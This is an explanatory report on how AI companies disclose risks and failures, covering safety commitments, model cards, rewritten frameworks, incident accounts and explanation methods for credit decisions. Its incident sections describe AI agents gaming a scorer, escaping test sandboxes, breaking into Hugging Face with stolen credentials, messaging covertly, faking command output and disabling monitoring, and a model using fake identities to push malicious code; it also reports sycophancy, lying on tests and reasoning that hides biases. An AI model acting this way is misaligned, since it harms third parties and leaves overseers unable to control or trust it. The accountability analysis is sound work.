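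Wan and colleagues also looked again at the security of model weights. Eight of their 13 companies now disclosed measures against theft, in some cases because the researchers had asked. That suggests some companies that received zeros in the White House study could have provided evidence but didn't.

The 2025 edition is still the latest. A less formal comparison from September 2026, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, covers 28 models from nine developers. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) describe the project in *Model cards...collect 'em all?* and note that most models now come with some combination of test results, safety evaluations and system cards. But developers often test different things, and two that report the same test may have used different versions, tools or settings. A bank choosing between two models could therefore read both system cards carefully and still not know which was safer.

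### Answers to the G7

The G7 governments have used a common questionnaire to try to make companies' disclosures comparable. It is part of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023 and which includes a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies that choose to take part answer 39 questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes the answers. It had published 19 reports by May 2025 and 24 by late November, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States.

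Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed all 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, one focused on specific models, and ten did both. Several marked a number of questions as not applicable. The open format allowed very different organisations to take part, including three with fewer than ten employees, but it also made the reports hard to compare, and comparison had been one of the main purposes. Participants said that preparing a report was useful internally.

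Bogen and colleagues recommend stronger checks on what companies report. With open questions and no page limit, a company can select its best practices, as Milgrom's salesman does with his data. Participants may prefer this freedom. When University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 participants and proposed ranking or scoring the reports, the researchers heard objections.

### Late and missing model cards

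A promise to publish a model card is easier to check, since anyone can compare the card's date with the model's release date. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies promised to be open about how they test their models and to disclose how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, although it was advertising the model as ahead on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" (Fortune, 2025). It published a six-page card on 16 April. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against unchecked AI development, the card did not mention outside testing. Google added a reference to external testers on 28 April but did not name them.

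In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "a troubling breach of trust" (PauseAI, 2025). Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo checks by the UK government's AI Security Institute and others (Nolan, 2025). In its reply, Google did not say whether the institute had seen Gemini 2.5 Pro before the public did.

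The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a release. Google labelled the model first as experimental and then as a preview. Google explains in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it publishes a detailed technical report once per model family, after the models become generally available. The detailed report came out in late June, three months after the public could first use the model. The lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access, and to commit to a timetable. Without such a definition, a company can set the due date of its model card by choosing when to call the model released.

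Companies other than Google also published late or not at all. Fortune reported that OpenAI released its Deep Research tool weeks before the system card. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it described as "not a frontier model" because some of its other models did better on many tests. Critics saw a retreat from earlier promises, but OpenAI may have complied with the wording of the White House commitments, which cover only models more powerful than the industry's best. Meta published a card for Llama 4, which Nolan found about as thin as Google's.

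Google has since published far more, though not every time. In November 2025 it issued the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate document on severe risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. On 12 February 2026, it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3. Gallagher covers the update in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for a new evaluation when an update materially increases performance. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later that Google had carried out additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher infers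 that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model, and that people had therefore used that model for seven days before it had a card.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, another model card from 2026, refers readers to an older model's card for the known limitations. Google documented Gemini 4 Argon much more fully. It first gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners, as Mills (2026) reported on 30 September in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*. Under the lawmakers' definition, this early access would not count as deployment. About two weeks later, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's approach to the model's safety. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, has sections on independent external testing and on whether the model deliberately underperformed in evaluations.

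### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can change a promise it finds too burdensome. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to putting a specified safeguard in place or pausing development if a model reached a certain dangerous capability. The third version, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause if the company couldn't meet its own safety thresholds.

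Gallagher reports two explanations from inside Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding such a capability could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

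Kaplan's reason concerns competition, but Karnofsky's is directly about disclosure. Under the old policy, the people testing a model knew that one result would hurt the company far more than the other. If they reported that the model fell just short of a threshold, outsiders could not tell whether this knowledge had influenced their judgment. Removing the pause makes bad news less damaging to report, which is probably the best argument for the change, but it also means that Anthropic has to do less in response to bad news.

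OpenAI and xAI kept their rules in place but argued about what they meant. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as "High" in cybersecurity under its own safety framework. Gallagher believed this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that the developer did not intend. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It added that it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

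In August 2025, xAI said that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time.

Gallagher argues for stricter standards and chose cases that support the argument. Nobody has counted how often companies follow their frameworks without incident, and outsiders would struggle to, because a company that quietly delayed a model might never mention it. But in each of these disputes, no independent body could rule before the model came out, so the company's own interpretation prevailed.

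### Cheap promises and costly ones

Companies have kept their promises most reliably where disclosure helps them sell or where they only had to join a group. All 16 signatories of the White House commitments reported what their models could do and belonged to a forum for sharing information. Wan and colleagues found the same preference for disclosing capabilities over risks in 2025. They attribute it to commercial incentives, since good capability results attract customers, while published risks may help someone sue the company.

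Cost doesn't fully explain the companies' scores. Supporting a project that helps citizens understand AI would cost a company like Microsoft almost nothing, yet none of the 16 companies earned the point for it. Half scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws, though these work better when more people hear about them. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, signed agreements that let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their models directly, despite a real risk of unwelcome findings.

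Companies also differ in how much they lose by being open. IBM even disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model had cost about $10 million to build, and it was the only company to list the licensed data it had trained on. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, as do Writer and AI21 Labs, which came second and third in the index. The theory of unravelling predicts more disclosure in markets like these, where the buyers are experienced. But Amazon, which Wan and colleagues also class as focused on businesses, scored only 39, which weakens the pattern.

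The largest developers did better in the White House study than in the 2025 index. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, the members of an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, took the top six places in the White House study. Microsoft declined to take part in the index, and the other five finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. The White House indicators also cover things the companies had promised to do, while much of the index covers disclosures they had not promised, such as where their training data came from.

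Promises may therefore have made a difference. But companies may also have promised what they were already doing, and Wang and colleagues lean towards this explanation for why the first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight only 45%. Testing the two explanations would require knowing what each company did before it signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making a commitment, companies should publish a report on what they have done to meet it and which of those steps they would not otherwise have taken.

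## What have companies disclosed when their own systems failed?

A company can choose when to publish a model card, but after a failure it often has to explain itself before it knows all the facts, and lawyers may later use the explanation against it. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all faced this since 2021. Useful points of comparison between their accounts are who found the failure first, how long the public waited to hear of it, what evidence the company gave, and whether anyone outside the company confirmed what it said.

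### Research that Meta kept to itself

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal research by Facebook, now Meta, on how Instagram affected teenagers. Facebook's researchers had been studying this for about three years. Instagram's algorithms choose much of what its users see. One slide from 2019 read: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied the documents before leaving the company.

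Facebook replied that the newspaper had misread the research. The one-in-three figure referred to girls who already felt bad about their bodies. For 11 of the 12 problems in one survey, such as loneliness and sadness, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram made it better than said it made it worse. Some of the findings came from as few as 40 teenagers. Facebook then published two of the slide decks with its own notes on their weaknesses. Some of this criticism was fair, because a teenager can't reliably say what caused her unhappiness. But Facebook raised it only after the leak and chose which two decks to release.

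Court filings later described a study with a stronger design. US school districts are suing Meta, and a brief from their case became public in November 2025. It alleges that in 2020 Meta studied what happened when people gave up Facebook for a week, and that they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the school districts, Meta then ended the project and kept the result to itself. A Meta spokesperson said that the study's method was flawed and that the plaintiffs had cherry-picked their quotations. Plaintiffs do choose quotations that help them, and outsiders would need the whole study to judge who is right. For five years hardly anyone outside Meta knew the study existed, so nobody could have drawn a conclusion from the company's silence.

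### Half the users missing

Also in September 2021, Facebook admitted that it had given academics faulty data. Through a programme named Social Science One, it had supplied researchers with figures on how people used the platform, partly so that they could study misinformation. Fabio Giglietto, of the University of Urbino in Italy, compared these figures with a report on popular posts that Facebook had published in August and found that the two didn't match. The researchers' data left out about half of Facebook's American users, the ones whose political leanings Facebook couldn't detect. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error. The New York Times reported the problem on 10 September.

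The gap could easily have misled researchers, since people with no visible interest in politics probably read and share different things from other people. Giglietto found the gap because Facebook had happened to publish a second set of figures on the same subject. Without it, researchers would have had little to check the first set against.

### ChatGPT's flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the chatbot praising terrible ideas and agreeing with whatever they told it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

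On 29 April, OpenAI said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Its second explanation, on 2 May, was more specific. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. The usual tests showed no problem, and a trial with a small group of users went well. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and released the model anyway. In the second explanation, it called this the wrong decision.

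In this second account, OpenAI gave dates, a likely cause and a list of changes, and admitted that people inside the company had doubts. Users could confirm that the chatbot flattered them, but they couldn't check the company's explanation of why without access to the training process.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents tried to cheat on the test, and in doing so got out of the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

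Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's network led its security staff to stolen credentials, and a day later the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July.

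OpenAI's statement came quickly and included serious admissions, among them that the models had used stolen credentials, but it made the company look better than later facts did. OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which was true of the activity on its own network but not of the break-in. It also described the test environment as highly isolated and mentioned no earlier warning signs. On 28 July, OpenAI added that the agents had also used four accounts on other services. On 5 August, at a security conference, it disclosed that agents had been leaving each other messages without permission since May.

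OpenAI published the full account on 26 August in a 37-page technical report. It said that around 26 May one of its teams had seen an agent using this improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led security staff to the agents again, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator control of a piece of internal software. They took the software offline, and the tests resumed on 7 July, a day before agents reached the internet again. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote more bluntly that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

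A company can correct its story without having hidden anything. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a dated correction preserves what a company knew and when, and that the real failure would be to change the claims silently. OpenAI dated its updates, but some of the facts that took longest to appear were among the least flattering. The time needed to reconstruct the attack explains part of the delay, though OpenAI's staff had dealt with the compromised software only two weeks before the first statement.

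OpenAI also worded one update narrowly. On 28 July it said that no model planned for release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. In August it disclosed that a different model, from the same family as its next product, Astra, had taken control of parts of OpenAI's own network on 19 July. Both statements can be true, but readers of the July update would hardly have guessed that the network incident had happened.

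### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI let outsiders examine evidence from the break-in. Two employees of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. OpenAI's own report includes very little of that reasoning.

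The investigators confirmed the general picture but revised OpenAI's July statement that the agents broke in to steal test solutions. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, explains that the agents had already worked out a way to produce the answers within four hours, but wrongly feared that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Of the about 1,200 agents that used the message board, 700 joined the attack, most commonly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. This matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the solutions better would not have stopped agents that already had them.

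In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the output of a command. The fakes were experiments and were easy to spot, and the investigators saw no sign that agents had managed to alter the original records. But if agents get better at faking output, a company could hand over its logs honestly and still mislead the people who read them.

OpenAI decided what the investigators could look into. Fortune (2026) reported that it asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and June and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. They were not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its internal inquiry or its plans to prevent a repeat, and they did not see its technical report in advance or verify it. They couldn't question the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 to get through the transcripts, although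 agents running on a version of GPT-5.6 had taken part in the attack. METR took no payment. In the opening statement, which beSpacific (2026) reprinted, the investigators said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

An outsider had therefore confirmed what the agents did during one week, but the public still had only OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and decided.

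### Staff warnings and a lawsuit

A month later, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) added that two employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed. Marcus (2026) reproduces the passage with this statement in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

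The newspaper had seen the emails, so they are better evidence than an anonymous recollection. However, nobody has shown that the monitoring the employees wanted would have caught the agents. According to Yang's (2026) summary of the article for the Chinese news site DoNews, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but needs to improve faster.

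On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company's promises about safety were deceptive and that it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from practices he calls risky. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". A court has yet to test these allegations.

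Bonta bases part of his case on OpenAI's own statements. He cites its disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report a month later in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Pusateri pointed to OpenAI's published reports as evidence that the company had responded openly, and said that every major AI lab had identified the same problem.

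Wan and colleagues suspected that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from publishing risks, and in this case a state used a company's own publications to sue it. OpenAI's competitors may decide to write less down. But Bonta's complaint about deception is based on the difference between what OpenAI promised and what it later reported, so a company could also reduce its legal risk by promising less.

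### Anthropic searches its own logs

Nine days after OpenAI's first statement, Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

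OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs, and it found three incidents. Willison (2026) noted that the earliest was from April. The State of AI reports that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusion. They might never have known about it if Anthropic hadn't looked.

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January. The company found it in August, in a set of runs it had overlooked, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an automatic filter flagged. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found nothing else as serious. Readers can't check a search of that size, but the disclosure lets them see how far Anthropic looked and why a first search deserves some doubt.

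Anthropic's disclosure is the clearest case here of a company reporting failures that nobody else was about to reveal. Anthropic reported them just after OpenAI had admitted something worse, which made Anthropic's news less damaging. Unravelling may have played a part, but Anthropic also learned from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for. Until then it had been silent because, like some of Dye's managers, it didn't know it had anything to report.

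### A failure in a government test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, from 25 to 28 July 2026, agents in its own cybersecurity tests took actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer (AISI, 2026). The project never accepted the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

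AISI's security team noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July, and AISI published a report on 4 August. Willison quotes AISI's count of 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two to an OpenAI model. AISI said it had partly enabled the behaviour by deliberately leaving internet access on and switching off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards.

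On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs and called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

In August, AISI was unsure how far the model realised that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations for AISI and reported the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. These results make it harder to excuse the attack as an honest mistake.

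XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one disagreement between Anthropic and AISI, over whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised the test. Anthropic's model had behaved badly and AISI had contained its test poorly, so each organisation had a reason to examine problems the other might prefer to overlook.

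### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The press reported this first. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 28 September) credited The Wall Street Journal with the news. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, confirmed that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

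Shelving a finished model costs money, and telling the public that it was deceptive might put customers off related models. But the announcement, two months after the break-in, also helped OpenAI somewhat by suggesting that its tests could stop a release. Because the tests were OpenAI's own, the public can't tell how close other models have come to failing them. OpenAI had less obvious benefits from disclosing in October that its agents could disable monitoring, and California soon cited that disclosure in its lawsuit.

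### When companies speak

The table leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI stopped that model before the public could use it.

| Case | Who found it first | How long until the public knew | The company's evidence | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's research on harm | Meta's own researchers | About two years for the 2019 slide, five for the 2020 study | Two slide decks with critical notes, after the leak | Newspapers and courts have the documents; their meaning is in dispute |
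| Facebook's faulty data | An outside academic | Weeks after the academic compared the figures | An explanation and an apology | The academic's comparison revealed the error |
| ChatGPT's flattery | Users, after some of OpenAI's testers had doubts | Days | Two written explanations | Users saw the behaviour but couldn't check the cause |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face; OpenAI had seen earlier signs | 3 days for the attack, 8 for OpenAI's role, about three months for the signs in May | A 37-page technical report | METR, for the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July |
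| Claude's four intrusions | Anthropic | Three to four months for the April incident, longer for the one in January | The number of transcripts searched and an analysis of the incidents | Anthropic collected transcripts to share with METR |
| Attack during the UK test | AISI | 7 days after AISI noticed | Anthropic's analysis of the runs | AISI investigated separately |

In most of these cases, the company spoke only after someone else had noticed the failure. ChatGPT's users, Hugging Face and AISI all had evidence that the companies couldn't control, so staying silent would have gained the companies little. In the case of Meta's research, all the evidence was inside the company, and the public waited years to learn of it. Anthropic volunteered such evidence about its intrusions, which shows that a company will sometimes do so, at least when a competitor has just done the same.

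The companies were also more open about their software than about their executives. OpenAI described its agents' movements almost hour by hour and admitted that staff on call had let a test continue. The public learned from a newspaper how executives had answered the two worried employees. OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT update is a partial exception. The company volunteered that it had released the update despite its testers' doubts, but it didn't say who had made the decision.

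Companies' first accounts often left out much of what mattered. OpenAI disclosed its testers' doubts only in its second explanation of the flattery, and the warning signs only in its August report. Anthropic found a fourth incident when it searched in August. This is a reason to ask companies for a dated follow-up as well as a fast announcement.

### Failures that nobody disclosed

These cases can't show how often AI systems fail or how often companies disclose the failures, because a failure enters the public record only if someone notices it and someone then makes it public.

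Suppose one company has 20 failures in a year, and notices and publishes all of them. Another has 100, notices 40 and publishes 10. The second company looks twice as safe on the public record, although it failed five times as often. OpenAI and Anthropic appear often in the table partly because they investigated and published a good deal.

The delays in the table are misleading in a similar way. The record of any recent year contains only the failures that have come out so far, which makes companies look quicker to disclose than they are. The 2026 disclosures look much faster than Meta's, but a failure from 2026 that takes five years to come out won't be known until 2031.

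The table does not include every failure. Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models left test environments and attacked other systems, according to Yang's summary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reported. The report covers only incidents that METR could learn about.

A list of incidents alone doesn't show how often failures occurred. Readers can work that out for a defined set of tests if the company also publishes how many cases it searched. Anthropic's first search found six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. For Mythos 5, AISI reported nine runs in 43, or about one in five. The two rates aren't comparable, because AISI deliberately gave the model internet access, while Anthropic's search covered many runs in which the model may never have reached the internet.

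METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. If staff logged incidents as they happened, before anyone knew which would become embarrassing, it would be harder to leave out the bad ones later. The log would still miss incidents that nobody noticed, such as Anthropic's from January and April, which went unnoticed for months.

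## How well can an honest company explain an AI decision?

When State and colleagues showed explanations to legal experts, they used a scenario in which a bank explains its decisions to customers voluntarily and without distortion. Even this bank has no record of why its model refused a customer. The model is a random forest, so a refusal may not come from any single rule that the bank could quote. The bank therefore needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the decision.

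Three well-known methods for explaining an AI decision are LIME, SHAP and the counterfactual explanation. They work with almost any model because they only require changing the inputs and observing the outputs. A bank can apply all of them correctly and still leave a customer with a false belief about why it refused her or what she should do next.

### LIME: a simple formula near one customer

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME in 2016. They relied on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near one case, much as a winding road looks straight over a few metres. The bank makes a few thousand altered copies of the application, some with a little more income and others with a shorter term, and runs its model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the scores, giving most weight to the copies that are closest to the real applicant. If the formula is linear,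 the bank looks for the coefficients *b* that make this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ wᵢ [ f(zᵢ) − (b₀ + b₁zᵢ₁ + … + bₖzᵢₖ) ]², where wᵢ = exp(−D(x, zᵢ)² / σ²)

Here f(zᵢ) is the real model's score for copy number *i*, and the part in round brackets is the simple formula's estimate of that score from the copy's *k* inputs. The bank squares each error, multiplies it by the weight wᵢ and adds up the results. D is the distance between the copy and the applicant *x*. Copies that resemble her less get less weight, and σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. If the coefficient for savings is −0.04 per $1,000, the bank can tell her that, in cases close to hers, another $1,000 in savings lowers the risk score by about 0.04.

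The bank has to choose σ, and its choice can reverse the answer. Suppose the customer has $4,000 in savings, and the model gives these risk scores when the bank changes nothing else:

| Savings | $2,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

If nearly all the weight is on the copies between $3,000 and $5,000, the fitted line falls by 0.04 per $1,000, and savings seem to help her. If all five copies have equal weight, the line rises by 0.024 per $1,000, and savings seem to count against her. Both lines are correct fits to the same model. An honest bank could also report how closely the line matches the scores, which would show that the second line fits badly, but the customer would have to know what that figure means.

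### SHAP: sharing the result among the inputs

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. They adapted a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley had devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP splits one applicant's score into a contribution φ from each input, plus the average score across everyone:

f(x) = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₖ + average score

To calculate the contributions, the bank starts as if it knew nothing about the applicant. It adds her inputs one at a time and records how much each changes the expected score, using other people's values for the inputs it hasn't added yet. The change depends on the order, so the bank averages it over every possible order. With 20 inputs there are about 2.4 quintillion orders, so the software uses shortcuts or a sample of the orders.

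A model with two inputs might approve a loan only if the applicant has both a steady job and savings. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, and the people in the comparison have neither a steady job nor savings.

| Order of adding | Change from the job | Change from the savings |
|---|---|---|
| Job, then savings | 0 | 1 |
| Savings, then job | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

Each input gets one half. A customer who reads that her job contributed half of her approval might think she would still have half a chance without it, but she would get no loan. Now suppose the model approves anyone who has either a job or savings. Whichever input the bank adds first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each again gets one half, although this customer could lose either one and still get the loan. Because the SHAP values are the same for both models, she can't tell from them whether she would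 still get the loan without her job.

Such a list is easy to calculate, as Bengio said, but it doesn't show how the inputs work together.

The same problem arises with real data. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. The doctor plots the SHAP values for age, sees that they are higher for older patients, and concludes that the model would predict a higher risk for a given patient if he were older. But Günther and colleagues found a patient whose predicted risk falls with age, even though the plot rises. Changing his age also changes the contributions of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, which the plot for age doesn't show.

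The doctor's conclusion would be safe if the model were additive, meaning that it calculates a separate amount for each input and adds them up. Each SHAP value would then equal the amount for that input, apart from a constant. Few complex models are additive, though some nearly are for a group of similar patients.

### Advice to save another $10,000

A counterfactual explanation avoids dividing responsibility for the decision among different factors. The bank searches for a hypothetical applicant whom the model would approve and who is as similar as possible to the real one, then reports the difference. In Günther and colleagues' example, a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account applies for a loan. The bank refuses and suggests that she increase her balance to $14,000 before reapplying.

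She can act on this. If her income rises to $55,000, she can save $5,000 a year, so she plans to apply again at 34. But the bank has told her only that the model would approve a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and exactly $14,000 in savings. It hasn't confirmed her assumption that the model would also approve her when she is older and earns more.

She assumes that more is always better, so $16,000 would do as well as $14,000. But a random forest divides applicants at many thresholds, and it might refuse her at $16,000 if the few people in its training data with more than $15,000 in a current account happened to default. Günther and colleagues show a forest in which a person who works the suggested number of hours gets a positive result but loses it if they work even more.

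She also assumes that the advice will still hold when other things in her life change. By the time she has saved the money, she will be two years older and earning more. If the model treats people over 33 differently, the bank may refuse her even though she has met its condition.

Finally, she may assume that similar people get similar advice, and tell a colleague with $3,500 in the bank to save about $10,000 too. In a complex model, a small difference in age or income can mean that the same increase in savings would not change the decision for him.

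Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual can be true of one imaginary person and give no reliable information about how the model treats anyone else. This happens when there is no region around the $14,000 case in which the model keeps approving, and no region around the applicant in which the same change keeps working. The applicant can't tell from the letter whether she is in this situation.

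### A card that sets out where the advice holds

Günther and colleagues want the provider to work out where an explanation holds and to state this in plain language on an explanation card. They built one for a decision tree trained on the same German credit records that State and colleagues used. The card advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. It adds that any higher amount would also work as long as she doesn't open a checking account, that her housing and other credits make no difference, and that a change in her job or number of dependants might alter the result. It also states that the same advice applies to people under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings.

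For SHAP, the card includes a plot of how far the prediction can move when age changes, calculated for 50 similar patients. The doctor can use the SHAP values to judge the effect of age if the band on the plot is narrow, but not if it is wide.

A card can't make a complicated model simple. If the advice holds only for balances between $13,990 and $14,010, an accurate card will show that the advice is practically useless. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't help the applicant get a loan. A single decision tree is also an easy case, because anyone can read the boundaries from its branches. Each method and audience needs its own card, and Günther and colleagues leave tests with real users to later work. The card also describes the current model, which the bank may have replaced by the time the applicant has saved for two years.

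User tests matter because even honest explanations confused the legal experts in State and colleagues' study. Nine experts completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. They saw SHAP values for the whole model, plus some combination of SHAP values, counterfactual examples and if-then rules for the individual customer. They preferred explanations of the individual case, but generally found what they saw incomplete and hard to understand. A small majority of those who saw the counterfactual examples thought a customer could use them to contest the refusal. One expert said that such an explanation "seems great to make a customer happy" but didn't help in judging the risk of discrimination.

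The experts gave nearly the same answers about the customer the model had rightly refused as about the one it had wrongly refused. With so few participants, this is only suggestive. But all these methods describe how the model reached its result without showing whether that result was right.

### When the model writes its own reasons

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, so a bank that used one to assess applications could send the customer that text. The text would explain the decision only if it reflected what drove the decision.

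In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models acting as loan officers. They used software to generate pairs of applications that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's name or the formality of the writing, and looked for differences that changed the decision without appearing among the stated reasons. They flagged a factor only if its effect was statistically significant and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

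Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one of two applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, and approved the other. Its reasoning mentioned religion in neither case. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious concern in the rejection and as outweighed by good credit in the approval. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped. Five of the seven models favoured women by about two points, mostly without citing gender.

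These effects are small, and Arcuschin and colleagues warn that some of the altered applications may have differed in more than the intended way. Their method worked well on biases they planted, finding 85% of those they had told a model to hide. But it can miss a bias that a model denies, because it counts a denial as a mention. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, often brought up applicants' backgrounds and dismissed them as irrelevant to lending.

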